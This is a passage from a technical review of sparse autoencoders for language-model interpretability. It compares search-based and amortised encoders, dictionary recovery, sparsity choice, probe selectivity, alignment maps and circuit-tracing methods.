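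Tuning FISTA's sparsity penalty also improved recovery for the other SAEs. The frozen-dictionary test set the penalty to 0.1, which is 1,000 times the value used to train the SAEs. Trying a range of penalties raised the MCC at 5,000 features to as much as 0.4, compared with about 0.25 for the encoders. This is still far below the score with the true dictionary, but it means the encoders caused some of the error.

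The paper's explanations conflict as well. In one appendix, which varies the number of dimensions M, FISTA with the true dictionary becomes nearly perfect once M exceeds roughly 2K ln(N/K), while the SAEs level off at an MCC of 0.2–0.5. The paper concludes that "the amortised encoder remains the bottleneck". The experiment can't establish this, because the SAEs also had worse dictionaries than FISTA did.

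The abstract in the proceedings of the 2026 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence makes the same claim more strongly. There, Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the amortisation gap "dominates all other error sources" and that a search helps substantially even with an SAE's dictionary. In the October 2026 version, they attribute the error to the dictionary instead, yet describe their changes to the published manuscript as minor. The abstract in the proceedings may therefore come from an earlier draft. The detailed results support a mix of the two explanations, with the dictionary causing most of the error in the ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs and the encoder causing much of it in the small TopK SAE.

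### Why DL-FISTA failed with large dictionaries

DL-FISTA's advantage disappeared as the number of features grew. With 5,000 features, the directions it learned had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, and its MCC was similar to the SAEs'. With 10,000, the MCC was about 0.3. DL-FISTA did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that its dictionary was generally wrong rather than overfitted to the training combinations. FISTA with the true dictionary still worked at these sizes. Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that learning large dictionaries is the main open problem.

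Too little training data may explain much of the failure. With 10 of 10,000 features active on each of 5,000 examples, each feature appears only about five times. In a separate test with 100 features, DL-FISTA's MCC rose from about 0.5 with 100 examples to about 0.98 with 1,000, where each feature had appeared about 100 times. If larger dictionaries need the same number of appearances per feature, 10,000 features would require about 100,000 examples, 20 times as many as in the experiment.

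Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder trained on far more examples and got near-perfect results on synthetic data, which also suggests that large dictionaries are learnable. They used different data, so this doesn't prove that DL-FISTA would succeed with more examples.

More data did not help the SAEs in the 100-feature test. TopK and ReLU levelled off even with 100,000 examples, and JumpReLU's MCC dropped from about 0.45 to below 0.1. So their problem at small sizes was not simply a lack of data.

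The number of active features matters too. With 1,000 features in total, DL-FISTA beat the linear classifier on new combinations when about 10 or fewer were active, but did much worse when more were active.

### Probing accuracy on language models

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then applied DL-FISTA to activations from Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-70M. The true features are unknown, so they evaluated the codes by training classifiers on them for eight text-classification tasks, such as identifying a review's rating or a text's language. The dictionaries had 16,384 features for Gemma and 2,048 for Pythia. The Gemma SAE used TopK.

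| Input to the classifier | Gemma-2-2B accuracy | Pythia-70M accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DL-FISTA code | 95.79% | 92.38% |
| SAE code | 94.63% | 92.21% |
| Raw activation | 95.62% | 92.21% |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA beat the SAE on all eight tasks, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and beat the raw activation on six. Its average lead over the raw activation was 0.17 points on both models. On Pythia, with 1,000 test examples for each of the eight tasks, that is about 14 more correct answers out of 8,000. Three training runs per method are not many for judging such a small difference.

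The Pythia dictionaries were trained on only 50,000 tokens, a tiny fraction of the number used in the GPT-2 comparison. The Pythia result is therefore weak evidence of how DL-FISTA compares with a well-trained SAE.

High probing accuracy doesn't require a correct dictionary. The classifier can combine many features, so no single feature has to match a concept. The synthetic experiments contain a clear example. With 10,000 features, a linear readout trained on the true strengths had an MCC of 0.07 across all features, but it detected the target feature with an AUC of about 0.93. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one.)

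Barin-Pacela and colleagues write that the results preserve the ordering from their synthetic experiments, but this is true only of the smaller synthetic dictionaries. At large sizes, DL-FISTA fell behind linear classifiers. Its success with 16,384 features on Gemma could mean that real activations are easier in some way, or that the tasks don't depend much on finding the right directions.

The probing tests did not withhold any combinations of concepts, and no public benchmark for language models withholds them either. The table also doesn't include FISTA on the SAE's frozen dictionary, so it can't show whether DL-FISTA outperforms the SAE because its dictionary has better directions or because it uses search to compute its codes.

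### The encoder's effect during training

In the frozen-dictionary test, researchers replace an encoder after it has influenced the dictionary, so the test doesn't measure what would have happened if they had trained with the better encoder from the start. DL-FISTA did use a strong nonlinear encoder throughout training, and its success on small dictionaries is therefore partly evidence in favour of such encoders.

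The experiments that start DL-FISTA from an SAE's dictionary support this interpretation. DL-FISTA raised the MCC on new combinations from 0.87 to 0.94 within five rounds of updates when it started from the TopK dictionary with 100 features. It started at 0.30 with a random dictionary and took about 50 rounds to reach the same level. ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries gave a smaller head start, but all starting points led to the same final MCC. Further training could therefore correct the SAEs' dictionaries once a search supplied the codes.

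The comparison with DL-FISTA doesn't isolate the encoder's effect either, because DL-FISTA also updates the dictionary differently and may have used a different sparsity penalty. The SAEs shared optimiser settings and decoder size and differed only in the encoder's activation function, yet their average similarity to the true directions ranged from 0.33 to 0.93. The choice of encoder clearly affected the dictionary, but TopK may have done best because it enforced the correct number of active features, not because it scored them more accurately.

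MLP encoders might improve the dictionary too, since O'Neill and colleagues found directions about 10% closer to the true ones when they trained with an MLP. To help separate this effect from the encoder's own effect on recovery, researchers could train one dictionary with a standard encoder and another with an MLP, using the same data and L0, then test both dictionaries with both encoders and with FISTA. To use the MLP with the other dictionary, they would have to retrain it while keeping that dictionary frozen. If FISTA recovered more features with the MLP's dictionary, the MLP would have helped training produce a better dictionary, even if replacing an encoder afterwards brought little gain.

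### Wrong sparsity can produce wrong features

The training objective is a third possible cause, because it can favour a wrong dictionary, either through absorption or when L0 is badly chosen. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated the effect of L0 with mutually perpendicular features, so, as in the toy model of absorption, there was no interference for a stronger encoder to correct.

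The paper's first example has five features in 20 dimensions, with an average of two active at a time. Feature 0 tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an L0 of 2 learned all five directions correctly. Another SAE started from this correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8. Training moved it away from the solution and mixed some of feature 0's direction into the columns for the other four. When feature 0 instead tended to be absent if the others were present, the SAE mixed in a negative amount of feature 0's direction.

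A simplified calculation shows why this lowers the error. Suppose that feature 0 is present with strength 1 on 40% of all inputs, but the code has no room for it. The decoder's bias can add 0.4d₀ to every reconstruction, which is the right amount on average. If feature 0 is present on 60% of the inputs where feature 1 is active, the reconstructions of those inputs are still short by 0.2d₀ on average. Adding 0.2d₀ to feature 1's column corrects this and lowers the average squared error from feature 0 on those inputs from 0.28 to 0.24, but the column then no longer represents feature 1 alone.

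In a larger test with 50 correlated features in 100 dimensions, the true L0 was 11. An SAE with this L0 learned the true features. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every learned feature. With an L0 of 18, the SAE also mixed features, though many remained correct. At an L0 of 5, the wrong dictionary had a mean squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for an SAE with the true directions. When the L0 is too low, the wrong dictionary therefore scores better in the usual comparison of reconstruction at equal sparsity.

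If SAEs with different encoders are compared at the same L0 and that L0 is too low, the one with the lower error may just have found a better mixture of features. A stronger encoder would not remove the incentive to mix features, and it might help training get closer to the wrong solution. The synthetic test doesn't show how large this effect is compared with encoder errors under superposition, because its 50 features fit into 100 dimensions without overlapping.

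To find a suitable L0 when the true features are unknown, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure the dot products between activations and dictionary directions that should be inactive. If most directions represent single features, most of these dot products should be near zero. Directions that mix features have larger dot products because they respond to several features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso rank all the dot products for a batch and look at a value far enough down the ranking that the corresponding features should be absent. In the test with 50 features, this value was lowest at the true L0.

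They then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 features on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. The measure rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Classifiers that could use only a few SAE features also did best at an L0 of about 200, which indirectly supports the same value. They found that many public SAEs have an L0 below 100 and concluded that most SAEs in use are too sparse.

The best L0 for one model may not suit another, so this doesn't establish that the GPT-2 comparison by O'Neill and colleagues used the wrong level. But their standard SAE and MLP both had fewer than 40 active features per token. If GPT-2 uses many more, training rewarded both SAEs for learning mixed features, and the MLP's lower reconstruction error would be weaker evidence of better recovery.

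Another option is to change the reconstruction loss. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui et al., 2026) proposes weighting parts of the reconstruction error differently, so that training focuses more on reconstructing the underlying features than the mixed activations. Cui et al. report that this makes the learned features purer and easier to interpret, which suggests that changing the objective can correct some recovery errors.

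## Whether a stronger encoder finds features the network uses

An encoder can produce an accurate description of an activation that includes features the language model never uses. This is why Bricken and colleagues worried that search methods might be "too strong". They argued that an SAE's encoder is built much like a language model's own MLP layers, so the two should be about equally good at separating features. A researcher whose team had tested inference-time optimisation took the same view in an online discussion of deeper encoders, calling the encoder's simplicity "in some ways a feature, not a bug".

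The argument has three steps:

1. The network reads its activations with simple operations.
2. A powerful encoder can extract information that those operations cannot.
3. Some of the features it reports may therefore play no part in the network's computation.

The first step holds for a single neuron but less clearly for several layers together. The second depends on how powerful the encoder is and what it is trained to do. The third only raises a possibility, and finding out how often it happens requires experiments on the network.

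### What later layers can read

A neuron in the next MLP layer computes one dot product with the activation, adds a bias and applies a nonlinearity. A standard encoder does the same for each feature, apart from normalisation. Attention also starts with linear maps.

The limits of a single-layer encoder therefore apply to neurons too. In the earlier example, features i and j have a dot product of 0.3, so when only j is present, with strength 5, a neuron that reads along dᵢ receives 1.5, as if i were present. A standard encoder with the same weights makes the same error, while a stronger encoder can avoid it. The stronger encoder's output then matches what earlier layers wrote into the activation, but the standard encoder's output is closer to what the neuron receives. The standard encoder may not have this advantage in practice, because its weights are trained for reconstruction and may not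 match any neuron's.

Several layers together can do more. An MLP layer adds Vσ(Ux) to the activation x, so if we ignore attention and normalisation, a neuron in the layer after it, with weights u, receives

u·x + u·Vσ(Ux)

The second term has the same form as a score from an MLP encoder, so in principle the network can extract a feature that needs one hidden layer, if it has enough spare hidden units. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 units per MLP layer, while the MLP encoder that O'Neill and colleagues trained on it has 8,448. The GPT-2 layer's output also has only 768 dimensions, so the layer can't make separate corrections for all 16,896 features at once.

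A long search is harder to defend in this way. The LCA model in the same experiment used 100 steps per input, and GPT-2 has only three or four layers left after the point where the activations were taken. Bricken and colleagues also noted that the network certainly isn't doing exact compressed sensing, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This is an argument against exact search, but not against an encoder with one hidden layer or a fixed number of ISTA steps, since neither solves the exact problem.

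O'Neill and colleagues reply that a single-layer encoder is too restrictive, because activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. But the objection is about how the network reads its activations, not how it produces them. A model might need ten layers to detect that a sentence is sarcastic and then store the result along one direction, where a single neuron can read it. The other participant in the online discussion gave a better reply by pointing out that language models don't have to extract everything from a layer "in a single step".

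A network may not use all the information it could extract from its activations. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022), in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle*, studied this difference with probes, which are small models trained to predict a property of the input from a network's activations. They argue that a probe should have exactly the same form as the component whose abilities it is meant to measure. To measure how much grammar an attention head could extract, they trained a new head to recover a sentence's syntax tree from the activations of BERT, a language model from Google. It extracted up to 28.0 of the estimated 31.2 bits of information about the tree of an average English sentence. A more restricted probe extracted only 23 bits, so a probe that is too simple can underestimate how much information is available.

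But when Pimentel and colleagues used BERT's own trained heads instead of the new one, none produced anything closely resembling a syntax tree. BERT's heads could have extracted the syntax, but no single head appeared to do so, though several might have done so together. Similarly, a standard encoder is a reasonable model of what one neuron could extract, and an MLP encoder of what two successive layers could, but neither shows what the network uses.

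### Control tasks for probes

Researchers who train probes have had a similar debate about complexity, because a powerful probe may learn the task itself instead of revealing what the network represents. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a measure of this called selectivity. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random part-of-speech tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could predict these tags only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

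They tested probes on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP was only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on the real tags but 21.6 points better on the random ones, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer to ten units restored much of the selectivity with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, the usual way of limiting a probe, did not reliably help. These results are another reason to test MLP encoders with small hidden layers in SAEs.

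Control tasks are still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents them as a baseline for probes. But selectivity also depends on the network. Hewitt and Liang found it was higher on ELMo's second layer than on its first, perhaps because the first layer makes it easier to tell which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) also questions the assumption that success on random tags must come entirely from the probe. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74% on random tags, only about 20 points below its score on real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it would be the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper indicated the opposite.

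A probe with more capacity doesn't always find more. *Refit the Probe* (2026) compared linear probes with probes that had one hidden layer, on networks trained on artificial tasks. On one transformer, the linear probe scored 0.961 and the nonlinear probe scored 0.969. On another, trained with a different kind of supervision, the linear probe scored 0.560 and the nonlinear probe scored 0.525.

### Maps that can match any algorithm

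One response to the problems with probes is to intervene on the network. In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm that the network might be using and look for where the network stores each of the algorithm's variables. They rewrite an activation in new coordinates using an invertible function called an alignment map. They replace the coordinates for one variable with those from another input, convert the result back into an activation, and run the rest of the network. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, they count this as evidence that the network implements the algorithm.

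Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this evidence is worthless if the map can be arbitrarily complex. Under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for any given output, each layer has some activation that produces it. Each activation then identifies its input, so a complex enough map can look up which output the algorithm requires and supply an activation that produces it.

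They also trained such maps on Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to work out who receives something. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the answer is Juana. Nonlinear maps matched the proposed algorithm perfectly even on models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, an eight-layer map was almost perfect throughout training, although the model only began to learn the task at around step 3,000. The accuracy of linear maps was closer to the model's own accuracy, but sometimes exceeded it.

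The nonlinear maps failed when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names not used in training, so testing on new kinds of input can expose a false match. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), Geiger, Harding and Icard relate the problem to an old philosophical worry that, with loose enough rules, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. They likewise suggest judging such mappings by how well they generalise and predict.

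*Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps link causally unrelated features in a way that imitates the variable researchers are looking for. In one task, such a map made the gender of a sentence's subject control whether the verb was singular or plural. The simplest maps, which only rotate the activation, avoided some of these false pathways but failed on tasks that needed a more flexible map.

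### How far the comparison applies to SAEs

An SAE's MLP encoder has less freedom to produce false results than a probe or an alignment map, because it isn't trained on the correct labels, as a probe is, or on the desired outputs, as an alignment map is. It won't learn a random tag for each word unless the tag helps to reconstruct activations from a few directions.

The linear decoder also restricts what a stronger encoder can do. With a fixed dictionary that has the restricted isometry property, an activation has at most one exact K-sparse code, so a stronger encoder can't find a different one. In practice, the dictionary is learned and reconstruction is only approximate, so an encoder can reconstruct activations well using the wrong features, as matching pursuit did in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic tests.

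A deep SAE lacks this protection because its decoder is nonlinear too. In the extreme case, its encoder could number every activation in the training set and return that number as the strength of a single feature. The decoder could then use the number to look up the activation. Reconstruction on the training set would be perfect with an L0 of 1, but the feature would be meaningless. The proof by Sutter and colleagues uses essentially this trick. A real deep SAE is far too small to do this for billions of tokens, but it might do something similar on a smaller scale.

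The comparison with probes therefore applies more strongly to deep SAEs than to MLP encoders with a linear decoder. But training rewards any SAE for representing parts of the activation that no later layer uses, because those parts also contribute to the reconstruction error. A stronger encoder may also represent these unused parts more accurately.

Networks with random weights, like those Heap and colleagues used, could serve as a control task for SAEs. The equivalent of selectivity would be an encoder's interpretability score on the trained network minus its score on the randomised one. If an MLP encoder scored higher than a linear one on both networks but had a smaller difference, its higher scores would be little evidence of what the network had learned.

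### The cost for circuit analysis

Even if an MLP encoder finds the right features, it makes circuit analysis harder. Circuit analysis traces how earlier features cause later ones, which is much simpler when each feature's score is a weighted sum.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) rely on this property in *Circuit Tracing*. They replaced the MLP layers of an 18-layer language model and of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku with cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder is like an SAE, but it predicts an MLP layer's output instead of reconstructing its own input. In the cross-layer version, a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The encoder is a standard one with a JumpReLU.

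For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns and the normalisation fixed, so that the direct path from one feature to another is linear. The influence of feature s on feature t is then

aₛ(dₛ·Jwₜ)

where aₛ is the strength of feature s, dₛ is its decoder direction and wₜ is the encoder vector of feature t. The matrix J describes how the fixed network carries a signal from one to the other. (If s writes to several layers, they add up the terms for all of them.) The score of feature t, before the threshold, is the sum of all incoming influences, including those from the input tokens and from reconstruction errors. For example, if two earlier features have strengths 2 and 4 and their weights are 1.5 and −0.5, they contribute 3 and −2, for a score of 1. The first feature made t fire, and the second held it back.

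They used this method to study how the 18-layer model completes an acronym for the invented "National Digital Analytics Group". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", each passing through features for saying that word's first letter and then to the output "DAG".

With an MLP encoder, each influence would first pass through hidden units. Suppose a hidden unit computes ReLU(p + q − 1), where p and q are contributions from two earlier features and both equal 1. The unit outputs 1, but removing either feature reduces the output to 0. Each feature therefore seems responsible for the whole output, and there is no obvious way to divide the output between them. A standard feature also has a threshold, but only one, and the contributions to its score still add up. An MLP encoder can have thousands, in hidden units with no known meaning.

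Researchers could avoid this problem by also holding fixed which hidden units are on, as Ameisen and colleagues do with attention patterns. The score would again be a sum, plus a constant. But it would leave out why the units were on or off, and switching units on and off is how an MLP encoder makes the corrections that a standard encoder can't. The weights between features would also differ from prompt to prompt, whereas with a standard encoder, Ameisen and colleagues can study weights that apply to all prompts. Those weights were often hard to interpret because of interference, but they helped explain how the model adds small numbers.

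The problem affects only what causes a feature to fire. Because the decoder is still linear, each feature of an MLP encoder writes in one fixed direction, so its effects on later layers are as easy to trace as before. An attention score is a product of two linear functions of the activations, so with a linear decoder it also splits into a sum over pairs of features (again ignoring normalisation). *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds them to the earlier graphs. An MLP encoder would not interfere with this method, but a deep SAE's nonlinear decoder would.

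Features that are easier to trace aren't necessarily the ones the network uses. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the 18-layer model with its MLP layers replaced, its most likely next token matched the original's on only half of the test prompts, although these excluded prompts where the original was very confident. They also warn that their graphs may describe a different mechanism from the one the model uses. To check, they changed the activations along feature directions, and the effects generally matched the graphs' predictions.

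### Causal tests of the features

Interventions are a better test of an SAE than of the alignment maps studied by Sutter and colleagues, because training fits those maps to the outputs that the interventions are supposed to produce. SAE training does not use a feature's effect on the output, so, as Bricken and colleagues point out, that effect can serve as a separate check. Researchers mainly use three kinds of intervention, which depend on the encoder in different ways.

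Researchers can test an encoder by replacing the activation x with the reconstruction x̂ and measuring how the model's predictions change. The result depends only on x̂, so it can't show whether the individual features are the right ones. A stronger encoder should usually do better on this test because its reconstruction is closer to x. Checking whether the predictions improve as much as the reconstruction does would be more informative. If an MLP encoder reduced the reconstruction error by 10% without improving the predictions, the gain probably came from parts of the activation that the model doesn't use.

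Steering adds a feature's direction to the activation without using the encoder, so two encoders that share a dictionary will get identical results. If each encoder was trained with its own dictionary, steering can show which encoder led to more useful directions.

**Ablation.** Researchers subtract fᵢ(x)dᵢ from the activation, which removes feature i in the amount the encoder reports. The result therefore depends on the encoder's accuracy. If a standard encoder reports that i has strength 1.5 when only j is present, ablation subtracts 1.5dᵢ. Because the two directions overlap, this also lowers the score along dⱼ by 0.45, and any change in the output might come from weakening j. A more accurate encoder would report 0 for i, so ablation would subtract nothing. An ablation that has no effect doesn't show that the network ignores the feature, since the network may hold the same information in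 other directions. *Refit the Probe* makes this point in its subtitle, "Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test".

Gradient pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit both improved the results of substitution tests, which is some causal evidence for iterative encoders. If the searches had mostly recovered details that don't affect later layers, predictions should have improved little. But substitution doesn't show that the network uses each feature. The attribute-editing test that favoured Vafaii and colleagues' method is more specific, although their method also used a different dictionary.

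The case for MLP encoders and deep SAEs rests more on interpretability scores. O'Neill and colleagues use these scores to argue that the MLP's features are valid, and write that better encoders "will be validated as we improve encoding evaluation". In *Deep sparse autoencoders yield interpretable features too*, Abraham lists ablation as future work. He expects most people to predict that ablation would have no clear effect on the model's behaviour, but he thinks the features' interpretability is a reason to question that.

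To test the objection, researchers could train a standard encoder and an MLP encoder on the same frozen dictionary and look for inputs where they disagree. Suppose the standard encoder gives feature i a strength of 1.5, while the MLP encoder attributes this signal to feature j and sets i to zero. The researchers would then subtract 1.5dᵢ from the activation. This should remove i's usual effect on the output if later layers process i as the standard encoder does. If they instead correct for j, they already treat i as absent, and the output should change little. As a control, the researchers could lower j slightly on its own to measure how much of the change comes from the overlap between the two features. They could also measure the effect on both the next layer and the final output, in case the network corrects for j only after several layers.
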